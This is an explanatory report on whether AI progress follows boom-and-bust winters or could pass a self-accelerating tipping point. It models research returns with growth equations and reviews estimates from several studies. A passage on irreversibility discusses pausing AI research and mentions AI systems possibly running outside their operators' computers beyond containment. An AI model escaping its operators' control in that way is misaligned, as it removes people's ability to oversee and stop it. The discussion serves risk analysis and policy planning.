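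When one method levels off, whether it causes a winter depends on whether another method is ready. When neural networks stalled around 1970, symbolic AI was well funded and the field kept growing. When expert systems stalled in the late 1980s, the statistical methods that eventually replaced them were developing partly outside the field, which may be one reason the second stall hurt AI much more. A third winter of this kind would require language models to level off before researchers had a replacement that investors believed in.

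An S-curve's slowdown is hard to detect early. On the standard curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the technology has used up, so at a tenth of its ceiling it is still growing at nine-tenths of its initial rate. In noisy data, that looks like steady exponential growth. It is also unclear what should count as one method. A historian could treat everything since 2012 as a single curve for deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, or split it into separate curves for image recognition, language models and AI agents. Choosing the curves afterwards makes it possible to fit almost any record.

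The tipping-point hypothesis is compatible with this account of the past. Its supporters can accept that every method levels off and argue that AI systems will eventually find the next one themselves, faster than people would have. The time between one method leveling off and the next appearing would then shrink, making a winter less likely.

### How often the predicted shape appears

Researchers have mostly tested the hype cycle on Gartner's own charts. In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) examined Gartner's reports on energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. For three of these (tidal power, solar panels and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it), they compared Gartner's account with counts of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's approach and recommended a mathematical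 model to quantify the company's judgements. But three technologies from one industry are too few to show how common the pattern is.

In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's technology databases and found that the evidence did not match the company's reports well. They did not dismiss hype itself, and suggested that researchers could look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing models of how technologies develop, without necessarily keeping Gartner's curve.

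Also in 2016, the investor Michael Mullany reviewed the previous 20 years of Gartner's hype cycle charts. *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*, a summary from his firm, Icon Ventures, says that Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well". Few technologies had gone through an identifiable cycle, and Gartner had failed to spot most of the important technologies early.

The clearest estimate of how often technologies follow the full cycle comes from a 2024 *Free exchange* column in The Economist, which extended Mullany's work with more of Gartner's data and its own calculations. Perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use. Many others came into wide use without a slump. Of those that slumped, about six in ten never recovered.

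If both figures describe the same group of technologies, about half of them must have fallen into the trough, because a fifth completed the full cycle and four-tenths of those that fell recovered. This is a rough inference from rounded numbers. It implies that the full cycle is rare mostly because about half of technologies never fall, and partly because about three in ten fall and never recover. The fall, which is the part that matters for a winter, would still happen about half the time. Even this may be too high for technologies in general, because Gartner chooses ones that are already attracting attention. AI is also an odd case to compare with any of them, since it is a whole field that has already come back from at least one slump.

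Gartner's recent placements of AI provide a small test of the hype cycle. In August 2024, Gartner (2024) placed generative AI, which produces text and images, past the peak of inflated expectations. A year later, Gartner (2025) put AI agents, which carry out tasks for users, at the peak. Its latest AI hype cycle describes a shift in concern from what generative models can do to whether applications are reliable and pay for themselves. That shift resembles the start of a trough, but Gartner also reports that organisations are adopting agents faster, and the wider AI boom has continued into 2026.

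Supporters of the model could reply that generative AI and agents are separate technologies at different stages, but most of today's agents run on the same language models. If each new use of those models gets its own curve, some part of AI will always be near a peak, and readers cannot tell from the chart whether money is about to leave the field.

### Misjudging which tasks are hard

The bell curve and the chain of S-curves don't explain why experts keep expecting too much even though they know the history. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Melanie Mitchell (2021) argues that the cycles repeat partly because people understand intelligence so poorly. She describes four fallacies that lead researchers to make overconfident predictions. Self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions are her examples of technologies that proved much harder than many people expected.

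One of the fallacies is to assume that tasks that are easy or hard for people are also easy or hard for machines. People walk across a cluttered room or follow a casual remark without conscious effort, so they don't notice how much these tasks involve. Chess takes them years to master, so a program that plays it well seems close to general intelligence. Researchers who reason this way will take success at chess as a sign that household robots are nearly ready.

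*Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report that summarises a talk by Mitchell, describes two related errors. People treat progress on a narrow problem as progress along a continuous path to general intelligence, and they describe programs in human terms. If a program extracts facts from a document, it is natural to say that it "reads", and then to assume that it has a human reader's other abilities. Mitchell thinks this sort of analogy is central to intelligence, which would help explain why experts make the mistake too.

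Her argument gives the cycle hypothesis a cause of over-promising that persists even as researchers gain experience, which the hypothesis otherwise lacks. Each new method succeeds at a different set of tasks, so researchers have to guess again what that success implies. But some of her examples have held up less well than others. ChatGPT appeared the year after her paper, and fluent conversation soon stopped being an obvious example of something machines could not do.

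People also overestimate how hard problems are, as Lighthill did with reading handwritten characters. Misjudging difficulty explains why forecasts are unreliable, but a regular cycle of booms and busts requires forecasts to be too optimistic during booms in particular. Competition for funding would make them more optimistic, as Moravec's account of the DARPA proposals suggests. But a field can miss its forecasts and keep its funding, as the self-driving car industry seems to show.

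### What past winters imply about the next ten years

A cruder approach is to count past winters without modelling their mechanisms. The usual history includes two, beginning around 1974 and 1987, in the 70 years since the field was founded in 1956, or one every 35 years on average. If winters begin at random at this constant rate, the chance that at least one begins in the next ten years is 1 − e^(−10 × 2/70), or about 25 per cent.

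No winter has begun since 1993, a common date for the end of the last one. At the same rate of two onsets in 70 years, the chance of 33 years without a new winter is e^(−33 × 2/70), or about 39 per cent. This calculation is slightly circular, because the quiet years helped to lower the rate. Using only the period from 1956 to 1993, which had two onsets in 37 years, the chance falls to about 17 per cent. Neither figure is low enough to rule out that winters still happen at the old rate.

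The trouble is how much the answer depends on what counts as a winter and which years belong in the sum:

| What to count | Chance of an onset within ten years |
|---|---|
| Only 1987, if Haigh is right that the 1970s had no winter | 13% |
| 1974 and 1987 | 25% |
| Those two, plus machine translation in 1966 and neural networks after 1969 | 44% |
| 1974 and 1987, but counting only boom years | 40% |

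The last row includes only boom years, because a winter can start only when there is a boom to end. There have been roughly 39 such years, if the booms ran from 1956 to 1974, from 1980 to 1987 and from 2012 to the present. Leaving out the other years raises the estimate nearly as much as doubling the number of winters does.

Even if everyone agreed on the count, two events are too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval puts the chance of a winter in a ten-year period anywhere from 3 to 64 per cent. The longer list of winters doesn't help much, because the additions affected single branches of AI and may not be independent of one another. The length of the current run without a winter is also uncertain. If the cold years from 2000 to 2010 in the illustrations that Pitkäranta and Hyvönen collected were part of the slump that began in 1987,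 the run is about 16 years instead of 33.

A constant random rate is also a strange way to model the cycle hypothesis that booms cause busts, because it makes a winter just as likely in a quiet year as at the height of a boom. A fixed interval between winters also fits poorly. The two onsets were 13 years apart, so the next ones would have come in 2000 and 2013. A winter starting in 2000 is arguable, but in 2013 the present boom was just beginning.

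Most importantly, the calculation assumes that the next ten years will follow the same process that produced the winters of 1974 and 1987. If those winters happened because the field depended on a few funders and had very little revenue, the old rate may be too high for an industry with many more customers. It could also be too low, because a boom that needs far more money to keep going might be more vulnerable when investors change their minds.

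## Growth models of a self-accelerating AI

The tipping-point hypothesis holds that past AI winters are a poor guide to the next ten years because AI systems will take over the work of improving AI. Economists have an equation for how research effort turns into technical progress. If the only change to it is that AI systems do the research, the equation shows when the feedback would speed progress up and when it would fade.

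### The equation for ideas

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995, and Tadepalli, like most people who model an intelligence explosion, starts from a version of it. For AI software, it reads:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

*A* is the level of the software. If *A* doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful work. *L* is research effort, roughly the number of researchers, and *c* is a constant that sets the units. The exponents work as follows:

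- λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work.
- β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4, then after each doubling of *A* the same researchers make progress only 2^(−0.4), or about 0.76, times as fast.

A fixed number of researchers therefore makes slower and slower progress. With these exponents, a field needs 2^(0.4/0.6), or about 1.59, times as many researchers each time *A* doubles to keep a steady pace. Jones suggested that technology had grown steadily in the past because a growing population kept supplying more researchers.

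### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. *L* is then the number of automated researchers that the chips can run, so when *A* doubles, *L* doubles too. Replacing *L* with *A*, and leaving out the constants, gives:

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^λ × *A*^(−β) = *A*^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as the software improves, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. The ratio λ/β is *r*, the returns to research effort, so the threshold is *r* = 1. Each doubling of *A* doubles research effort, while keeping the growth rate constant takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort, which is less than double only if *r* is above 1.

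*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, makes the comparison with a toy model that uses no exponents. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the third takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, and progress fizzles out. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and if the requirement keeps growing at that rate, each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, and the outcome depends on whether the number of papers needed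 more than doubles each time.

The assumption that *L* grows in step with *A* is safest when better software makes AI systems cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues call it potentially questionable when the software makes them more capable, because it is unclear how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth. Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The standard equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. If he is right, the equation understates the effect of improvements in capability, and an explosion could be easier to reach than it implies.

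### Two worked cases

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, then *r* is 1.5 and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^0.2. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the last.

If β is 0.75 instead, *r* is 0.8. The growth rate is proportional to *A*^(−0.15), and each doubling takes 2^0.15, or about 1.11, times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the total times are:

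| Improvement in software | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 times (5 doublings) | 23 months | 30 months | 37 months |
| About 1,000 times (10 doublings) | 35 months | 60 months | 100 months |
| About 1 million times (20 doublings) | 43 months | 120 months | 383 months |
| Infinite | 46 months | Never | Never |

The columns differ little for the first two years or so, and enormously after that. When *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take 1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + … = 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7, times as long as the first.

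The value of *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.2, *r* is still 1.5, but each doubling takes only 7 per cent less time than the last, and the series adds up to about 15 times the length of the first doubling.

Progress can also be very fast when *r* is below 1. In an example from Forethought, *r* is 0.7 and software takes one month to double just after full automation. Each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the one before, but the software improves about thirtyfold in under a year.

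### Why the infinity never arrives

When *A* becomes infinite, the equation no longer describes anything real. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) cites a 1960 model in which world population became infinite in 2026. Population growth had been accelerating, and the total rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. Then growth slowed, and a 2019 United Nations projection showed population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. The feedback ended because technology kept improving but no longer led to ever more people.

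In AI, time itself is one thing that could break the feedback. Developers have to design, train and test a system before it can help to build the next one, and the growth equation leaves this delay out. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls it the *generation time*. (He uses the letter *r* for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, so his values are not comparable with those given here, although both have their threshold at 1.)

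If every generation takes at least some minimum time, however short, *A* never becomes infinite, because only a limited number of generations fit into any period and each adds a limited amount. *A* can become infinite only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to stay finite. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AI did the research behind faster chips, and each doubling of chip speed halved the time needed for the next. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on, for a total of four years. But if generation times shrink only as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum has no limit, and *A* stays finite at every date, however large the gain from each generation.

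Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent might redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but better methods for a model's initial training take months, and a successor to today's chip-printing technology might take decades. The fastest cycles of self-improvement improve only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out early.

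A minimum time per generation greatly changes the case where *r* is 1.5. Suppose each generation doubles *A* and none can take less than a month. The doubling time falls from six months to about one month after 13 doublings, in month 39, and then stays constant. By month 46, when the model without a minimum reaches infinity, the software is about a million times better than at the start. Progress is no longer accelerating, but the software still improves about 4,000-fold a year, compared with fourfold at the start.

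Ord finds it plausible that an explosion would go through these phases:

- Phase 0: human researchers produce steady exponential growth.
- Phase 1: AI takes over more of the research and shortens the generation time, so the growth rate climbs.
- Phase 2: the generation time stops falling, and growth is exponential again at a much higher rate.
- Phase 3: the software approaches a ceiling, and the curve levels off.

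The accelerating equation could describe phase 1 well, even though it fails later. Ord lists several reasons growth could stop well below the limits of intelligence. Neural networks might use the available computing power poorly, silicon chips might fall far short of what physics allows, or the training data might lack information about whole areas of life. Two explosions could therefore end at very different levels of intelligence.

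Growth can also keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite. If *A* grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after, and so on, it would eventually overtake every exponential curve but always remain finite. Some measures can also become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes is infinite once it makes none. Ord notes that METR's time horizon is somewhat like this, since an infinite value would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable on the kinds of task tested.

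Some research steps have to wait for others, which limits how many researchers can usefully work at once. The exponent λ reduces the benefit of each additional researcher but never removes it, so with λ alone, an infinite workforce would make infinitely fast progress. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a separate parameter for this limit. Chan and colleagues also point out that economists have checked these equations against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates an explosion would involve.

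### Telling a tipping point from a speed-up

AI could make research much faster without passing a tipping point where the speed-up sustains itself. Suppose that software has been doubling every six months when automation suddenly multiplies research effort by ten. With λ at 0.6, progress becomes about four times as fast, and the next doubling takes six or seven weeks. If *r* is 0.8, the pace then drops with each doubling and returns to its original level once the software has improved 10,000-fold. That improvement takes about 3.4 years, compared with 6.6 years at the old pace.

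Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines the tipping point by a number much like the reproduction number of an infectious disease. This number is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which progress gets harder. If it is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and if it is below 1, the improvement's effects die away. For Jones's equation, the number is λ/β, or *r*, if every gain feeds back into research.

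In practice some gains get lost, because a result fails its evaluation, waits for human review or never makes it into the next system. If *r* is 1.5 but only 60 per cent of the gain reaches the next system, Burtsev's number is 0.9 and there is no tipping point. A company could therefore cross the threshold by improving its review process, without making its AI systems more capable.

Delay also limits growth. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month development cycle, the effect of a small improvement can grow by at most half every six months, however many chips the company has. A newly self-amplifying process may therefore look like ordinary progress for some time. Conversely, more money or staff can produce rapid progress without changing the reproduction number. Burtsev concludes that a steep benchmark curve does not show whether progress is self-amplifying, and that researchers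 need to measure the feedback over successive cycles. Ord is more pessimistic. He argues that researchers cannot confirm or rule out an explosion from measurements over a limited period unless they already know the form of the equation, because later returns may be much better or worse than earlier ones.

A tipping point also doesn't require full automation. In Tadepalli's model, AI does a growing share of research tasks and people do the rest, and extra work on one task cannot fully make up for too little on another. If AI systems become cheaper to run but cannot do any new tasks, the work left to people eventually limits progress. If they can do more tasks but don't become cheaper to run, the same computing power is spread over more work. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI systems both take on new tasks and become cheaper to run fast enough.

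The requirement for running costs is again *r* > 1. The requirement for new tasks depends on how well tasks substitute for one another. With the exponents from the *r* = 1.5 case and the degree of substitution Tadepalli uses, each doubling of *A* must let AI take over at least a sixth of the tasks that only people could do. At that rate, the share left to people never reaches zero, but it shrinks fast enough that it doesn't stop the acceleration.

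### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

These models show what happens if *r* stays above 1, but not whether it will. Thorstad argues that nobody has given good reasons to expect such growth to last. He is criticising an ambitious version of the hypothesis, in which machine intelligence keeps accelerating until it is orders of magnitude beyond human intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers defends a version in which a machine's intelligence ends up at least as far above the cleverest person's as that person's is above a mouse's. Thorstad thinks such a claim starts out improbable and so needs strong evidence.

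He doubts the claim for several reasons besides its size. Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck can also hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of the work speeds up without limit and the last tenth does not speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Physical limits also matter, since the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

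Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to computing resources. Exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad finds the best-known philosophical arguments too weak to overcome these doubts. Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent systems, citing Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available.

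Nick Bostrom assumed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a given effort always produces the same percentage improvement, however advanced the system is. In Jones's equation, that means setting β to zero, so that ideas never get harder to find. Bostrom cited Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, as if roughly constant effort had sustained it. But research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up the pace only by greatly increasing its effort.

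This is a good answer to Bostrom, but later modellers do not need his assumption. Many of them, as Thorstad acknowledges, include diminishing returns as β and ask whether the feedback is strong enough to overcome them. Thorstad's own example suggests that it could be. At one doubling every two years, Moore's law produced about 21 doublings over those 43 years. An eighteenfold rise in effort therefore means that each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the last, far below the 100 per cent at which *r* would equal 1. The comparison is rough, because research spending pays for equipment as well as researchers, and better chips do not by themselves produce more chip designers. But it shows that ideas can get much harder to find without *r* falling below 1.

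The modellers also answer the objection about bottlenecks by pointing out that a process running ten times faster still produces ten years of progress in one, which would count as an intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense. Ord thinks a speed-up of that size would bring many of the same dangers even if the shape of the growth curve never changed. He also points out that chess ratings are logarithmic. A steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, so it is unclear whether progress in chess has been linear or exponential. His point about chess does not answer Thorstad's examples from weather and protein folding, and it should also make believers in an explosion cautious about any curve that seems to be accelerating.

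*Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to philosophical critics, separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and presents the weak version as much better supported and nearly as worrying for AI safety. Some such division seems right. Thorstad's objections are powerful against growth over many orders of magnitude, because *r* would have to stay above 1 throughout and past data covers only the early part. They are much weaker against a few years of rapid acceleration. Steady growth is also a doubtful default. In the standard model, once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, steady growth requires *r* to be exactly 1, which also needs an argument.

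### What "irreversible" can mean

The tipping-point hypothesis also claims that progress will not fall back. This could mean that the software never gets worse or that its improvement cannot be stopped, and the growth equation implies only the first. *A* never falls in the equation, but the process still needs chips, electricity and people's permission. If someone switches off every automated researcher, *L* drops to zero and the software stops improving until someone switches them on again.

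The equation implies that an explosion recovers from partial setbacks. Suppose investors panic and half the chips go out of use. With λ at 0.6, half as many automated researchers work at about 66 per cent of the old pace. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by about 15 per cent, so progress is back to its old pace after three doublings. Recovering from the loss of 90 per cent of the chips would take about ten doublings. If *r* is 0.8, which is below the threshold for an explosion, the old pace never returns unless someone supplies more chips, so the same crash could cause a lasting slowdown.

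Recovery of this kind still requires someone to keep paying for power and to let AI systems do the research. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to withhold that permission, such as limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period and procedures for pausing particular research work in data centres. They warn that it may be too late to act once an explosion begins. More capable systems might also keep running outside their operators' computers, where they would be hard to contain. That would be irreversible in a much stronger sense, but whether it happens depends on whether people keep control of the systems, not directly on *r*.

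A pause at one company might not be enough. Burtsev shows that an industry can be self-amplifying even if no single company is, because improvements spread through shared software, publications and staff who change jobs. If two similar laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gains 0.4 from the other's advances, together they reach 1.1. The number would fall to 0.7 if either laboratory stopped or if they stopped sharing.

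Self-amplification can also end without intervention. In Burtsev's model, the reproduction number can fall below 1 as researchers use up the improvements that one approach allows, though the gains already made remain.

Forethought suggests that people might unintentionally keep growth close to *r* = 1. They could put up barriers when progress seems too fast and remove them when it seems too slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed restrictions during the COVID pandemic. AI progress would then look steady even though the underlying feedback was strong enough for an explosion. It would accelerate if people removed the barriers permanently.

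## Estimates of whether AI research gets harder faster than AI gets better

Estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort, fall on both sides of 1, the threshold above which fully automated research would speed itself up. Researchers disagree mainly about how heavily research depends on computing power and how fast AI software has been improving.

### Counting papers and budgets

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), an essay for Epoch AI. The estimates cover computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of papers in each subfield, and measured its results using existing estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a given performance had fallen. They fitted the growth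 equation to this data and got central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models.

The uncertainty is large. The 90 per cent range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, starts just above the threshold of 1, but the ranges for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) extend below it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind describe a similar result from an earlier study of software, whose median estimates were above 1 in several areas, but not by a statistically significant margin. The researchers concluded that explosive growth in software was plausible and worth preparing for.

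Paper counts are a crude measure of effort. Many language models use residual connections, a design inspired by computer vision, yet the count for language research leaves out the vision papers. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress, so they assumed the rate was constant. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew rapidly over the same years. Some of the gains credited to better ideas may have depended on that growth, in which case the true *r* is lower. The true *r* could also be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training.

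Ho and Whitfill tried a second method that needs no papers, using figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025:

- Spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year.
- Staff numbers grew about 2.3-fold a year.
- Computing power took about two-thirds of the research money, so its growth gets two-thirds of the weight.
- Software improved about threefold a year, a figure taken from studies of language models in general.

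With these weights, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. If progress is steady, *r* is the growth rate of software divided by that of research input. The continuous growth rates are 1.10 and 1.15 a year, so *r* is about 0.96.

Both methods use data from years when researchers and computing power grew together. In an explosion driven by software alone, the number of automated researchers grows while the stock of chips stays the same. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research input, doubling the researchers multiplies the total by only 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates by three, which puts all the central values below 1. The estimate for language models falls from 1.9 to about 0.6, and only the very top of its range would still be above 1.

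### From *r* to a tenfold speed-up

Chan and colleagues use the estimates without this correction, because their calculation sets shortages of computing power and data aside. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so the growth rate of software is proportional to *A*^0.39. Each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, and the pace is ten times higher after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and round up to nine doublings:

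4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The result depends on λ and the starting pace as well as *r*. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast, as if they made one another more productive and never duplicated work. Only the ratio of λ to β can be estimated from steady growth, so the data gives little support for 1.40 in particular. If λ is 0.6 and the ratio stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about three years instead of 17 months. The assumed starting pace, doubling every 4.5 months, is about a sixfold improvement each year, compared with the threefold rate in Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI calculation. With the threefold rate and the original λ, the speed-up takes about 29 months. Neither change prevents an explosion, but the estimate of "about 1.5 years" is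 one of a wide range of possible results.

### How strong the feedback is now

Chan and colleagues' calculation begins after AI has taken over all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong the feedback is today, while people still do much of the work. They look for a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress speeds up without any growth in staff or computing power. To test for one, they multiply three quantities and compare the product with 1:

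- **The return to research.** This is *r* again. They set it to 1, because software and research input have both roughly tripled each year.
- **How much better software raises capability.** Doubling the software's efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- **How much capability raises research effort.** This is the least known of the three, so they work out how large it would have to be.

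If *r* is 1, research effort has to double each time the software doubles, which is every 4.5 points. Each point therefore takes about 15 per cent more effort.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing two of Anthropic's models. When the company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown any uplift for engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have reported a fourfold uplift from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 per cent a point. Meeting the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same range. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and they conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

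An average over 16 points can hide a recent change, however. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, the latest figure would be 17 per cent, already above the threshold. The threshold itself also depends on how fast software has improved, and the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list vary a great deal. The highest, tenfold a year, comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If research input has tripled each year, the estimates imply:

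| Software improvement per year | What the estimate covers | *r* | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Initial training, largest models | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All software | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All software | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, an observed 9 per cent would mean that the acceleration is already self-sustaining. But research input may have grown more than threefold, which would lower *r* and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

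Cunningham's result and Chan's are compatible. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling the software doubles research effort, as it might under full automation. Doubling the software now raises research effort by just under half, according to Cunningham and colleagues' figures. It is still unknown whether further automation will close that gap, and whether *r* will still be high enough if it does.

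### Why Naam finds a much weaker loop

The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with less than twice as strong on Cunningham and colleagues' survey figures.

Another method in their paper, based on what companies spend on running AI systems for research, shows how the larger gap could arise. Older studies imply that a model one ECI point better is worth having 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the old one. If a company spends a tenth of its research budget on running such systems, a one-point gain adds a tenth of that, or 1.5 to 3 per cent, to total research effort. The feedback would then have to be 5 to 10 times stronger.

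The match with Naam's range may be a coincidence, since the one-tenth share is only an illustration and no company publishes its real share. But the method gives a much weaker loop than the uplift surveys do. It also implies that companies would have to spend at least half their research budgets on running AI systems before the loop reached the threshold. Its weak point is the figure of 15 to 30 per cent, which combines two studies of different tasks and different generations of models.

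Naam also doubts that large numbers of AI agents can do what the models assume. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one set of research tasks, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. That would be equivalent to about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the token count is wrong by a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that systems as good as top researchers would cost no more to run than today's systems.

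Naam (2026) argues in a follow-up post, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, that extra agents solve many problems faster but help much less with harder ones. In the experiments he examines, the gains often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. If research works the same way, software that runs twice as many agents provides much less than twice the research effort. Naam admits that he has less experimental data than he would like.

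The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are also sceptical of an explosion. They find that AI progress has sped up, but that each unit of it has cost more in research spending than the last. Their economic model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That would mean only that β is above zero, which is limited evidence against an explosion because the outcome depends on whether β is larger than λ. Chan and colleagues' calculation already uses a β of about 1. Rising costs may also come partly from the scale used to measure progress. Each additional ECI point takes about 17 per cent more training compute, or an equivalent improvement in software, so points tend to get more expensive even if research does not get harder.

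### Computing power for experiments

Researchers usually have to test an idea by training models with it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its products. An automated workforce of millions would have to share the available computing power.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested how well researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. They fitted two economic models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues think their interpretation depends largely on whether useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, the data suggests that software improvements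 alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion. More efficient software would not solve the problem, because it would increase the frontier model's effective size by the same factor as it reduced the computing power needed for a given experiment.

There is some evidence that the size of an experiment matters. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute, so a small test could have missed most of its value. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this danger with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either training compute or software quality, whichever is smaller. If training compute stays at 10, improving the software from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but further software improvements have no effect until training compute increases.

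However, researchers already predict the performance of large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might learn to do this better. Careful design could also make each experiment more informative. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed and say more data is needed to settle the question.

Economists often model this kind of bottleneck with a formula in which one input can partly replace another:

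pace = (½ × *K*^ρ + ½ × *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*K* is computing power and *L* is research labour, both relative to today's levels. When ρ (rho) is negative, each input limits what the other can do. If ρ is −0.2 and labour becomes unlimited while computing power stays at today's level, the *L* term vanishes and the pace rises only to (½)^(−5), or 32 times today's. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a limit of about 30 for this value of ρ. If ρ is −1, the limit is only 2. A thirtyfold speed-up would still be an intelligence explosion, but a twofold one would not. Epoch AI has said it knows of no good estimate of ρ for AI research.

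### Data

AI companies trained their earlier language models largely on text from the internet. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of this text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can quickly check which ones succeed. Feedback is also quick in much of AI research, where an agent can make a change and measure the effect, but it is slower and more expensive in biology.

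*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, presents both sides of this dispute. Tom Davidson of Forethought, who also signed Chan and colleagues' paper, expects automated researchers to find ways of learning from far less data. People show that this is possible, since a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, a tiny fraction of what Waymo's self-driving cars needed.

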